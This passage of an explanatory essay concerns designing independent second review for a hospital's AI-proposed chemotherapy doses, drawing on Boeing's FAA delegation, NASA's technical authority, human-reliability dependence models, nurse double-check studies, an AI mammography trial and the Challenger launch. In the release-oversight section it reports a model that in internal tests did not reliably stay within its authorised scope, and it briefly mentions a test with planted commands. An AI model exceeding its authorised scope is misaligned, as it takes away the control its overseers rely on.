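5. The inspector accepts or rejects the work by the standards in the manual. If the mechanic has to redo it, the manual also sets the procedure for inspecting it again.
6. If a shift ends halfway through, the airline must make sure that someone completes the work and the inspection before the aeroplane returns to service. The record identifies whoever approved the work.

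The manual must also bar anyone from overruling an inspector except supervisors in the inspection unit and people senior enough to have overall responsibility for both inspection and maintenance. A maintenance foreman who needs the aeroplane at the gate by six can't overrule a rejection, but he can call the executive in charge of both departments, who can overrule it and probably also worries about late departures. Commercial pressure can therefore still decide the matter, but only through a few senior people whom an investigator could easily identify.

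The words "at that time" appear to let someone work as a mechanic on Monday and an inspector on Tuesday, as long as they inspect a different job and the inspection unit supervises them on Tuesday. That would suit a hospital with only eight qualified pharmacists, where one might help plan doses for one clinic and review those of another. But two people who swap roles may be lenient with each other, and a ban on inspecting one's own work wouldn't prevent that. The hospital could look for pairs who regularly approve each other's proposals and almost never reject one.

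### Boeing employees who approve for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets some manufacturers' employees approve designs and aeroplanes on its behalf. More than 1,000 Boeing employees, called unit members, do this work. They represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them and profits when they approve.

DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led a House investigation of Boeing, report that 39% of respondents to an internal company survey in November 2016 perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was developing the 737 MAX at the time. One of these aeroplanes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019.

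The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how Boeing handled a faulty alert on the MAX. The alert was meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed about the angle at which the wing met the air. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that it worked only on aeroplanes with an optional display, fewer than 20% of the total. The company concluded that the fault didn't affect safety and postponed the repair until 2020. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines about the fault, and had delivered about 200 aeroplanes with an alert that didn't work by October 2018, when a MAX crashed and killed 189 people.

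Boeing and the FAA both maintain that the alert was not critical to safety. Even so, the FAA's acting head wrote that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design. The committee doesn't describe anyone pressing the employee to agree, and he or she may have thought the delay was harmless. But the FAA didn't hear about the decision, even though its representative took part in it.

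In 2021 the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found that Boeing's structure did not ensure that unit members were adequately independent. HSToday reported that Boeing also agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two enforcement cases alleging undue pressure on unit members or interference with them.

Congress had by then passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. A section now in the U.S. Code, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, forbids supervisors at manufacturers of large aeroplanes to interfere with unit members and sets a civil fine for each violation. The text at FindLaw defines interference as "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the member improperly. Giving members other duties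 that conflict with their approval work also counts. But the definition probably doesn't cover a manager who quietly passes over a stubborn member for promotion. Members must report interference to a company office, which investigates and then informs the FAA.

The Act also required a review by outside experts, who held more than 250 interviews and published their findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. By then Boeing had separated the management of unit members from its design engineers and business units, and had appointed an ombudsperson to advise them. The panel thought that these changes had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and layoff rankings. Some unit members said that their leaders had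 treated them differently or changed their assignments.

Some engineers had new supervisors "on paper" but had little or no contact with them and still reported to the old ones. A member's company supervisor, who influenced the member's pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of the member's approvals. FAA staff said Boeing had bypassed the gate by reaching agreements with FAA managers that overruled unit members and the FAA's oversight team without consulting them.

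A hospital could check whether its separation exists in practice by asking each pharmacist to name who wrote her last appraisal, who approved her last leave and whom she calls when a dose is late. It could also check whether the pharmacists who reject most often get worse shifts. With only eight pharmacists, a pattern could easily be chance, but it would be a reason to ask questions.

The FAA announced in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. A month later, the inspector general judged the FAA's own efforts to resolve Boeing's production problems and address allegations of undue pressure "not effective", according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024).

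Since then Boeing has regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aeroplane is safe to fly. The FAA had withdrawn that power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The FAA (2025) let Boeing issue some of these certificates again from September 2025, in alternate weeks with the agency's own inspectors. The FAA (2026) then announced that Boeing could issue all of them from 20 July 2026, because eight months of data had shown comparable production quality whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates.

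Alternating the reviewers was a sensible test, and more than most organisations do. But the FAA's announcement gives no figures, and Boeing knew that the agency was comparing the results. Issuing the certificate is also the last stage of production, so most of the aircraft's quality is already determined when somebody signs. The comparison can't show whether a unit member would refuse to sign in a week when Boeing badly needed the delivery.

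### NASA's technical authority

NASA dealt with the same conflict by giving its checkers a separate chain of command. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven astronauts, because foam had struck its wing during launch. The managers responsible for the shuttle's budget and launch dates could also waive its technical requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended in its 2003 report that a separate technical authority take over those requirements, with the sole power to waive them. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

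NASA adopted a version of this. Its engineering, safety and medical authorities have their own reporting lines and funding from outside the projects they check. A project manager who wants to accept a remaining safety risk needs their formal agreement, and if the risk is to people, those people or their representatives must consent too.

The arrangement had a public test in 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch. The two men did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery came home safely. Griffin had authority over both the launch schedule and the people checking it, like the airline executive who can countermand an inspector. The separate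 chain of command couldn't stop him, but he had to overrule two senior officials openly.

At the hospital, the power to waive requirements matters as much as the power to reject a dose. The hospital's sorting rule sends a dose to full review if, for example, the kidney test is old. A clinic manager who can't change the pharmacist's decisions could still loosen that condition so that fewer doses reach the pharmacist. Only someone who isn't responsible for the clinic's waiting times should be able to change the rule.

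### England's rules for mental health assessors

English law goes into more detail about personal conflicts. Two doctors normally have to recommend detaining someone in hospital for a mental disorder, and an approved mental health professional, often a social worker, usually makes the application. The Mental Health Act once listed the doctors' conflicts of interest. Section 22 of the UK Government's *Mental Health Act 2007* (2007) replaced that list with a power for ministers to make regulations, which now cover the professional as well.

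The UK Government's *The Mental Health (Conflicts of Interest) (England) Regulations 2008* (2008) bars assessors with a financial interest in the outcome from taking part. If the patient would go to a private hospital, only one of the two doctors may be on its staff. Assessors may not be closely involved in the same business as the patient or another assessor, or employ or direct the work of either. They also may not be a relative of either, even a first cousin, or a former spouse.

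The rule about teams is looser. An assessor may not assess a member of their own clinical team, and the three assessors may not all come from one team, but two may. So as long as one assessor comes from outside, the regulations allow some shared loyalty, and the patient may benefit from being assessed by people who already know the case.

Only the restriction on teams has an exception for urgency. An assessor may go ahead despite it if they judge that the application is urgently necessary and that delay would seriously risk the health or safety of the patient or others. An assessor with a financial interest, a business tie, a family tie or authority over a colleague may not go ahead, even in an emergency. This distinction is sensible because a remote hospital may have only one team on duty at night, but it can usually find a doctor who isn't related to the patient.

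All these conditions are easy to check, which also makes them easy to avoid. For example, the list of relationships doesn't include close friends. The assessor who wants to use the urgency exception also decides whether the case is urgent, so a hospital that copies this exception should have someone else review each use afterwards.

The regulations took effect on 3 November 2008 and still appear to be in force. Parliament has since passed the Mental Health Act 2025, but the changes that took effect in February, as listed in Mental Health Law Online's *MHA amendments on 18 February 2026*, don't concern conflicts of interest. Neither do the two sections that took effect in April, according to the same site's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026*.

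### Independence from the data and the AI model

Two people with no common employer, manager or relative can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same machine. Ghanem points out that two organisations could satisfy IEEE 1012 completely while licensing the same AI model, and would then share its blind spots.

Buying the second model from a different supplier helps less than it seems to. Ghanem cites Tihanyi and colleagues, who examined about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. He also cites two preprints on combining different models' programs by majority vote. In one, by Ron and colleagues, a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, by Nogueira and colleagues, a vote among five gained less than half the reliability that fully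 independent programs would have. A second model is therefore worth having, but the hospital shouldn't count it as a separate opinion before testing both models on the same known errors.

Airlines must guard against a similar danger. A twin-engined aeroplane on a long ocean crossing depends on its second engine if the first fails, but a mechanic who misunderstands a job could damage both. The eCFR generally forbids airlines to work on two matching critical systems during the same maintenance visit if bad work could make them fail. If the airline can't avoid it, a different technician must work on each system, or a second qualified person must directly supervise the one who works on both. Someone must then test the systems.

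The hospital can require its suppliers to disclose in writing which AI model each product uses and where its data come from. A supplier might later switch to the same model as its competitor in a routine update, so the contract should require notice before any change.

Even a pharmacist who recalculates the dose with ordinary software relies on the laboratory result being correct. If somebody mislabelled the blood sample, the AI system and the pharmacist will both use the wrong patient's kidney function. Only new evidence can reveal that error, which is another reason for the second kidney test the pharmacist requested for the carboplatin patient.

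### Who can stop the release of an AI model

Employees of companies that build AI models do much of the checking of whether each new model is safe to release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns this work to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the risks and makes a recommendation but can't block a release. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision, and the board may reverse it. This procedure may soon change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

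In September 2026, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release it, so internal checks can evidently lead a company to hold back its own product. But one case doesn't show what happens when the test results are less clear or a competitor is about to release something better.

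Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An outside evaluator who works inside the company can find out much more than one who receives a finished model a week before its release. But access doesn't give the evaluator the power to block a release. If the chief executive releases the model over the evaluator's objection, the evaluator is at most free to tell the public.

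Whether that is enough depends on who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whether a release has to wait for their answer. Each company should publish these terms. A company could honour its pledge and still weaken the check by giving the evaluators an earlier version of the model, or by choosing a firm that gets most of its income from the company. If evaluators had a fixed term and were owed their fee whatever they found, the company would gain less by dismissing them and they would gain less by flattering it. For now, only OpenAI's chief executive and board can block a release there, and they also answer for the company's revenue.

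### What separation costs

Reviewers from outside the organization are more independent, but they know less about the case and need more time. Suppose the invented hospital hired an outside pharmacist who needed ten minutes per review instead of six and caught 60% of the errors instead of 70%. Her 49 daily reviews would take more than eight hours, compared with just under five for the hospital's own pharmacists.

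The outsider might still be the better choice if the hospital's pharmacists often gave in to pressure. If they detected 70% of the wrong doses but approved one in seven of those anyway, they would stop 60%, the same as she would. If they gave in less often, replacing them would make the hospital less safe and slower. So the case for full separation depends on how often reviewers approve something they believe is wrong, which few organisations have measured.

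Strict separation can also stop useful conversations. The expert panel on Boeing found that some unit members and their colleagues hesitated to discuss whether a design met the rules, and that people sometimes saw heated technical discussions as interference. At some sites, engineers who did approval work couldn't easily exchange information with designers while a design was still in development, and the panel thought this might be hampering the engineering. A pharmacist who isn't allowed to talk to an oncologist about a patient will likewise miss facts that never reached the record.

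The regulator's time is limited too. When the FAA returned the certificates to Boeing, it argued that its inspectors could now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they can find a fault before it is sealed inside a wing. This argument is reasonable if the inspectors do move to the factory floor.

The hospital can therefore let its pharmacists work on the ward and talk to the oncologists as much as they like, provided the cancer clinic has no powers it could use against them. The head of pharmacy, who doesn't run the clinic, sets their pay and rota, and her own targets don't include the speed of review. Only another qualified pharmacist who had no part in the proposal can reverse a rejection. Once a month, an outside pharmacist reviews 40 of the past month's proposals without seeing what the hospital's pharmacists decided. If she keeps rejecting doses that they approved,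 and a closer look at the records shows she was right, the hospital will have to find out whether they missed the errors or felt unable to refuse.

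## When to require a second reviewer

The hospital's rota gives every first dose a second review, which takes 30 minutes a day. Each pharmacist misses 30% of wrong proposals, and the two will probably miss some for the same reason. If an old kidney test looked current to the first pharmacist, it will probably look current to the second as well. The share of wrong proposals that gets past both is therefore probably higher than 9%, which is what we would expect if their misses were independent (30% × 30%). Dependence is the degree to which one reviewer's miss makes the next reviewer's miss more likely. The stronger it is, the less likely the second review is to be worth the 30 minutes.

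### How much a second reviewer adds

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, offer a way to estimate this. Their handbook, a draft for the NRC, sorts dependence into five levels. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses an error with probability N. Each level has a formula for the chance that she misses it when a colleague has already done so:

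| Dependence | Chance of a second miss | With N = 0.3 | Wrong proposals approved, per 1,000 | Correct proposals rejected, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (One reviewer only) | | | 300 | 30 |
| Zero | N | 0.30 | 90 | 59 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.335 | about 101 | 58 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.40 | 120 | 55 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.65 | 195 | 45 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 300 | 30 |

The formulas for low, moderate and high dependence raise N, the probability that the second pharmacist misses an error when working independently, by a twentieth, a seventh and half of its distance from 1. Even with no dependence, the second pharmacist stops only 210 of the 1,000 wrong proposals, because the first has already stopped 700.

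The last column shows how many correct proposals are rejected, assuming that each pharmacist wrongly rejects 3% of them (another invented figure) and that either pharmacist can stop a dose. Two independent pharmacists reject 59 correct proposals in 1,000, compared with 30 for one pharmacist. The increase is smaller if their judgments are dependent, because correct doses that look odd to one pharmacist tend to look odd to the other. For the hospital's five first doses a day, the second review delays at most about one extra correct dose a week.

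Swain and Guttmann used judgement to set the fractions for the five levels. They chose values that gave believable answers for nuclear plant work, and they tell analysts to use real data wherever it exists. They also had much more reliable workers in mind. For someone who misses 1% of errors, even low dependence raises the chance of a second miss to about 6%, and high dependence raises it to about 50%. Of 1,000 wrong proposals, two such reviewers would let through 0.1 if they were independent and about five if they were highly dependent. So dependence wastes more of the second review when the reviewers are good, and a hospital can't solve the problem by hiring better pharmacists.

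Two reviewers can be worse than one if each relaxes because the other is there. If each misses 45% of errors instead of 30%, then at high dependence about 326 of every 1,000 wrong proposals get through, compared with 300 for one careful pharmacist.

### Why two people miss the same error

Swain and Guttmann explain their levels of dependence with a tax return. If someone adds a column of figures and checks the total by adding in the same order, the check is highly dependent on her first attempt. Adding from the bottom up lowers the dependence, though she may still misread a 3 as an 8 both times. If she waits a day and starts afresh, her new arithmetic is practically independent of the old, but she will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again. A tax firm that works from her records depends on them completely, so even perfect arithmetic won't help it catch a false but believable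 expense.

Chemotherapy errors differ in the same way. A second pharmacist who does her own calculation will catch most arithmetic mistakes, but she may well read an unclear protocol the same way her colleague did.

The handbook also works through a case in which a technician uses test equipment to adjust three safety sensors. Once in 100 times he sets up the equipment wrongly, which throws off all three. The handbook assumes that when the second sensor also needs adjusting, he becomes suspicious nine times in ten and rechecks his setup. He therefore gets all three wrong once in 1,000 times, compared with once in a million if he got each one wrong independently once in 100 times. A pharmacist can also catch a shared error by noticing an unlikely repetition. If one patient's kidney function appears to have collapsed overnight, the patient may be ill, but four such results in a morning suggest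 a fault at the laboratory. She will notice this only if she reviews several doses from the same morning.

Swain and Guttmann expect more dependence between two people when they have similar status, training and responsibility, and when they do their tasks close together in time and place. They call full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual" and recommend assuming the higher level of dependence when in doubt.

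By contrast, Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, treat independence as the normal case and ask analysts to justify any dependence they assume. They are working at a larger scale, because SPAR-H, a later method for estimating human error in nuclear plants, deals with whole episodes of work instead of single switches and buttons. They trace dependence to a misunderstanding of the situation that carries over from one action to the next. A second error is no more likely than usual if the first person understood the situation and merely slipped, but a misunderstanding lasts until new information corrects it. A long wait or a different crew may not be enough to correct it, because a whole organisation can share the same wrong belief.

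Two pharmacists reading one file about one dose are much closer to Swain and Guttmann's case, so the hospital should assume at least moderate dependence until it has measured the level. Whaley and Kelly suggest, in guidance that nobody had evaluated when they published it, that new evidence lowers dependence more than a new reviewer does. The first pharmacist could start with the laboratory results, and the second could start by phoning the ward to ask how the patient is. The second might then hear about three days of vomiting that nobody had written down.

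### Keeping the first answer hidden

In an independent check, the second person doesn't know the first person's answer. In a primed check, they have already heard or seen it. Saying "I make it 575, can you check that?" is enough to prime a colleague.

The order of work can also reveal the first pharmacist's decision. If a dose reaches the second pharmacist only after the first has approved it, she knows that decision before she opens the file. The hospital should send each first dose to both pharmacists at the same time and show neither the other's answer until both have decided. The second pharmacist will then also review doses that the first would have stopped, but the half hour on the rota already covers all five first doses.

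Each reviewer also records her own filtration rate before seeing the AI system's proposal, as in any full review, because seeing it first could influence them both.

### What double checks achieve on the wards

For decades, hospitals have had two nurses check high-risk drugs before giving them. In Westbrook and colleagues' *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers noted how each check happened. A reviewer who didn't know whether anyone had double-checked a dose then compared it with the patient's records to find errors.

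The hospital's policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for 93.5% of them, but 3,296 of those checks were primed and only 36 were independent. Doses that received the required check were not significantly less likely to contain an error than doses where nurses skipped or didn't finish it (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), and the errors were not significantly less serious.

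Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. At that rate the nurses spent about 355 hours on mandatory checks with no detectable benefit.

The study found no detectable benefit, but it could have missed a real one. Only 231 of the mandatory checks were missing or incomplete, so the comparison group was small, and the interval runs from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. The nurses may also have skipped checks mostly on doses that were easy to get right, which would hide a real effect. 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independent checking works. The study is good evidence that a rule requiring two nurses produces primed checks, and moderate evidence that primed checks achieve little.

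The voluntary checks had a better result. Policy didn't require a second nurse for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses asked for one 416 times. Those 416 doses were less likely to contain an error (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95), and the errors were less serious. A nurse who asks for help may have a real doubt, which gives her colleague something in particular to look for, or careful nurses may both ask for checks and make fewer mistakes. The observations aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The first would support giving the hospital's pharmacists a button that calls in a second reviewer for any dose, with no reason required.

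Earlier research was no more conclusive. Koyama and colleagues' *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 looked at whether double checks reduced harm to patients. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so hospitals can't tell which kind most of the studies tested.

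In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies to find out why nurses skip required checks. Across the studies, nurses carried out between 52% and 97% of the checks that policy required. They skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medication rooms, because no second nurse was free, or because they thought the risk was low. Some who thought the risk was low deliberately skipped the check when they trusted themselves and their colleague. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record each check appeared to improve compliance, but only four of the studies tested any remedy, and the evidence was limited and inconsistent.

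A barcode system can prove that two people scanned a drug, but it doesn't solve the problem Westbrook's observers found. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers often count a documented second check as compliance, regardless of its quality. They recommend that hospitals define independent checking in writing, require it only for higher-risk situations, and provide the staff to do it. They also warn that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work, which is another reason to hide the first reviewer's name as well as her answer.

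All this research concerns nurses giving drugs, where both people check the same syringe side by side. Pharmacists reviewing files on separate screens can work independently much more easily, because the software can enforce that independence.

### Two signatures on a flight

Scheduled airline flights in the United States need the agreement of two people: the pilot in command and a dispatcher on the ground, who plans the route and fuel and follows the weather. Under the federal regulation 14 CFR 121.663, they may sign the release for a flight only if both believe it can be made safely, so either can stop the flight by declining to sign.

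The pilot's check of the dispatcher's plan is not independent, because the pilot reads the plan before deciding and both work for an airline that loses money when the flight is late. But they know different things. The dispatcher can see a line of storms 500 miles away and knows which airports have closed a runway, while the pilot knows that a warning light came on during the last landing and that the first officer looks unwell. The regulation also requires both of them to judge whether the flight as a whole is safe, so the pilot isn't merely confirming the dispatcher's fuel figures.

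We can't tell from American airlines' safety record how much the second signature contributes, because every scheduled flight has one. But the design addresses the weakness that Whaley and Kelly identify, because each signatory has information that could change the other's mind. The hospital could copy it by asking both pharmacists whether this patient should have this dose today, rather than asking the second only to confirm that 5 × (90 + 25) = 575, which is true whether or not the dose is right for the patient.

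### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The American military's two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon. Each must know enough about the task to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. The rule protects against someone who steals, sabotages or tries to use a weapon, whether out of malice, under coercion or during a mental breakdown.

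When a two-person rule is meant to stop one person from acting alone, the two people have to watch each other, so separating them would defeat the rule. They don't need to form their own opinions of the decision. The two officers who launch a land-based missile confirm that the order is genuine, and then must act together to carry it out. If the order is genuine but based on a false alarm, their agreement provides no protection.

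A hospital has to guard against both theft and error. To keep a technician from diluting a drug and selling the rest, it needs two people in the room while the pharmacy prepares the dose. Catching a wrong dose requires two people who can't see each other's answers. A policy that just requires "two signatures" doesn't tell staff which of these to do, and they will probably choose whichever is quicker. Collusion defeats the first arrangement, so the hospital should change the pairs often, and the second fails when both people make the same mistake.

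### Whether AI can be the second reviewer

Pharmacists are expensive, and an AI check could review all 120 doses in minutes. The EU's AI Act will require two people for remote biometric identification, so an AI system can't be one of them. Elsewhere, whether an AI system can be the second reviewer depends on whether it catches the errors that people miss.

The largest trial of AI in place of a second human reviewer is MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial that randomised about 106,000 women. Under standard practice, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms. In the AI group, software scored each woman's images for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. According to results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the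 standard group. False alarm rates were similar, at 1.5% in the AI group and 1.4% in the standard group.

The number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening, is a better sign of how well a screening method works than the number of cancers it finds, because some of the cancers found might never have caused harm. The trial's results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial met its goal of showing that the AI group did not do meaningfully worse. Screening also detected a larger share of all cancers in the AI group, 80.5% compared with 73.8%.

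The MASAI trial is strong evidence for using AI to decide which cases need a second reviewer, but weaker evidence for using AI as the second reviewer. The software couldn't approve anything by itself, and a radiologist read every image. The radiologists could also see the AI's score, so their readings weren't independent of it, and the trial can't show how they would have done without it.

Unlike the hospital's pharmacists, who already review an AI system's work, the Swedish radiologists also had no draft answer to check, so the AI added a new opinion. At the hospital, an AI reviewer that shared the first system's blind spots, as models from different suppliers often do, would approve the wrong doses that most need stopping.

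People and AI can have different blind spots. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the automated check blocked most of the commands the testers had approved.

Before buying a checking product, the hospital can measure how often the product misses the same errors as the pharmacists. Suppose the hospital collects 200 past proposals known to be wrong. Its pharmacists miss 60 of them, product A misses 40, and product B misses 60. Of the 60 that the pharmacists missed, A also misses 36 and B misses 18. These wrong doses would get past both reviewers, so B is the better second reviewer even though it misses more overall. The hospital would also have to compare how many correct doses each product stops, and should repeat the test whenever the dosing system or the checking product changes.

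An AI check that passes this test should be able to put a dose on hold, but not to release one that a pharmacist has rejected. With this limit, it can cause false alarms and delays, which the hospital can count, but it can't override a human objection. Where the hospital requires two people, the AI check shouldn't count as the second unless the hospital has shown that it catches at least as many of the errors the first pharmacist misses as another pharmacist would.

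### A rule for requiring two people

The number of errors that a second review stops, on average, is:

share of proposals that are wrong × chance that the first reviewer misses × chance that the second then catches

At moderate dependence, the hospital's second pharmacist catches 60% of what the first one missed. At six minutes a review, her time buys very different amounts of safety depending on where she spends it:

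| Proposals that get a second review | Share wrong | Second reviews per error stopped | Hours per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doses | 2% | 278 | 28 |
| All 49 doses in full review | about 4.7% | 118 | 12 |
| Doses with a newer kidney test than the AI system used | 15% | 37 | 4 |

First doses justify a second review, despite looking like a poor choice on these figures, because the hospital lets an approval carry over to later rounds. A wrong first dose that passes both pharmacists could reach the patient six times, so stopping it may prevent six overdoses, with under five hours of pharmacists' time spent per overdose prevented. The doses with a newer kidney test deserve a second review too, but the hospital should first have the AI system recalculate them with the new result, which may remove most of the errors without taking any of the pharmacists' time.

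The hospital should also compare the benefit of a second review with that of reviewing a dose nobody has checked. If the sorting rule works and only 0.2% of the 81 doses it passes are wrong, a pharmacist reviewing those doses would stop about one error per 700 reviews, so a second review of a first dose is a better use of her time. If the rule fails and 2% are wrong, she would stop about one error per 71 reviews, and the hospital should give every dose a first reviewer before it gives any dose a second.

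The specification can therefore require two people when all of these are true:

1. A wrong decision could kill someone or cause permanent harm, and staff could not undo it in time.
2. The second review stops more harm per hour than the same time spent on longer first reviews or on proposals that nobody reviews.
3. The second reviewer is qualified and can decide without knowing the first answer, preferably with some evidence of her own.
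4. The decision can wait for both of them.

If the third condition is not met, the hospital should keep one reviewer and give her more time. It still needs two reviewers where the law requires them or where the danger is misconduct.

Two pharmacists who work independently will disagree on about 65 of every 1,000 proposals if 20 of the proposals are wrong and, as before, each pharmacist misses 30% of wrong doses and rejects 3% of correct ones. The dose is wrong in only about eight of those 65 cases, so the pharmacist who objects will usually be mistaken, and her colleagues may start to discount her objections. But a dose they disagree on is still about six times as likely to be wrong as an average one.

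Letting a third pharmacist cast the deciding vote would release about 55 correct doses without further delay, along with two or three wrong ones. That tradeoff may be worthwhile where delay is as harmful as error, but it isn't for most chemotherapy doses.

If the two pharmacists disagree, the dose should stay on hold. The pharmacist who objects has to name something the hospital can check, such as the date of a kidney test, and the hospital then checks it. If the objection is right, the oncologist submits a new proposal, and both pharmacists review it from the beginning. If the objection is wrong, the pharmacist can withdraw it and approve the dose. Some disagreements will be matters of judgement, such as whether a frail patient can tolerate the full dose. A third qualified pharmacist then decides, and she may approve the dose only if she can explain in writing why the objection doesn't hold.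 Neither seniority nor a two-to-one majority is a sufficient reason to approve it.

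## Making it safe to reject and handling disagreement

Holding a dose when two pharmacists disagree protects the patient only if a pharmacist with doubts objects. She may keep quiet if objecting means filling in a form and arguing with the oncologist while the queue grows.

### What a rejection has to do

Some nuclear reactors can adjust their output as demand on the electricity grid changes, which engineers call load following. American rules for new reactors, adopted in 2026 and set out in the Code of Federal Regulations, allow this only if an operator or an automatic system can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten the plant's safe operation or that its equipment can't meet. If this condition is met, the rules lift the usual requirement for a licensed operator to monitor the plant during such changes.

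At the hospital, a rejection likewise has to stop the dose. The pharmacy's software shouldn't print a label for a rejected dose, and the staff who mix the drugs shouldn't accept the same order by phone or on paper.

Rejecting should also take no more effort than approving. The buttons in the review file are already the same size, but most of the work of rejecting comes after the click. The pharmacist should be able to pick a reason from a short list or type a few words. The software then notifies the oncologist and the nurse, and the clinic explains the delay to the patient. If the pharmacist had to do all this herself, with eight proposals waiting, she would have good reason to dismiss a small doubt.

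A rejection must also leave the patient safe. Rejecting a carboplatin order usually means the patient waits, but a patient who has had high-dose methotrexate can't wait for leucovorin. If a pharmacist rejects a change to the leucovorin schedule, the schedule she approved earlier should stay in force until someone resolves the disagreement.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching. The Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes how Thiokol reversed that recommendation in little more than two hours.

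The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight more soot had blown past the first of the two rings in a joint than ever before. At 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers presented this evidence by phone to NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, and at the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

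The evidence linking cold to leaks past the O-rings was thin, since soot had also passed a ring on a flight launched at 75°F. When someone asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, rejected Thiokol's reasoning. By his own account, he objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch and said it might mean waiting until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice.

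Joe Kilminster, who managed the booster programme for Thiokol, at first supported his engineers. Then, according to most witnesses, he asked for five minutes to confer privately with his colleagues. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, but the commission concluded that Thiokol reversed itself at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Both accounts can be true, because a customer who says he is appalled puts pressure on a supplier even if he doesn't ask it to change its position.

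The five minutes became thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then decided in favour of launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in support of it.

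Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Because the burden of proof was reversed, the lack of data at low temperatures counted in favor of launching.

When Kilminster read out the new recommendation, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. That silence shows little about what the engineers thought, because Boisjoly had already made his case twice and nobody had asked for his view of the final text. Reinartz's question worked like monitoring, since the launch would go ahead unless somebody objected.

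The objection never reached the people who could have stopped the launch. Reinartz's deputy had advised him to alert Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme, but Reinartz decided not to. Towards midnight he and Mulloy phoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters and didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy said afterwards that the launch broke no written temperature limit, so the question belonged at his level. Marshall's director, who was outside the chain of command for launches, heard at five in the morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it, and was reassured by Kilminster's signed fax.

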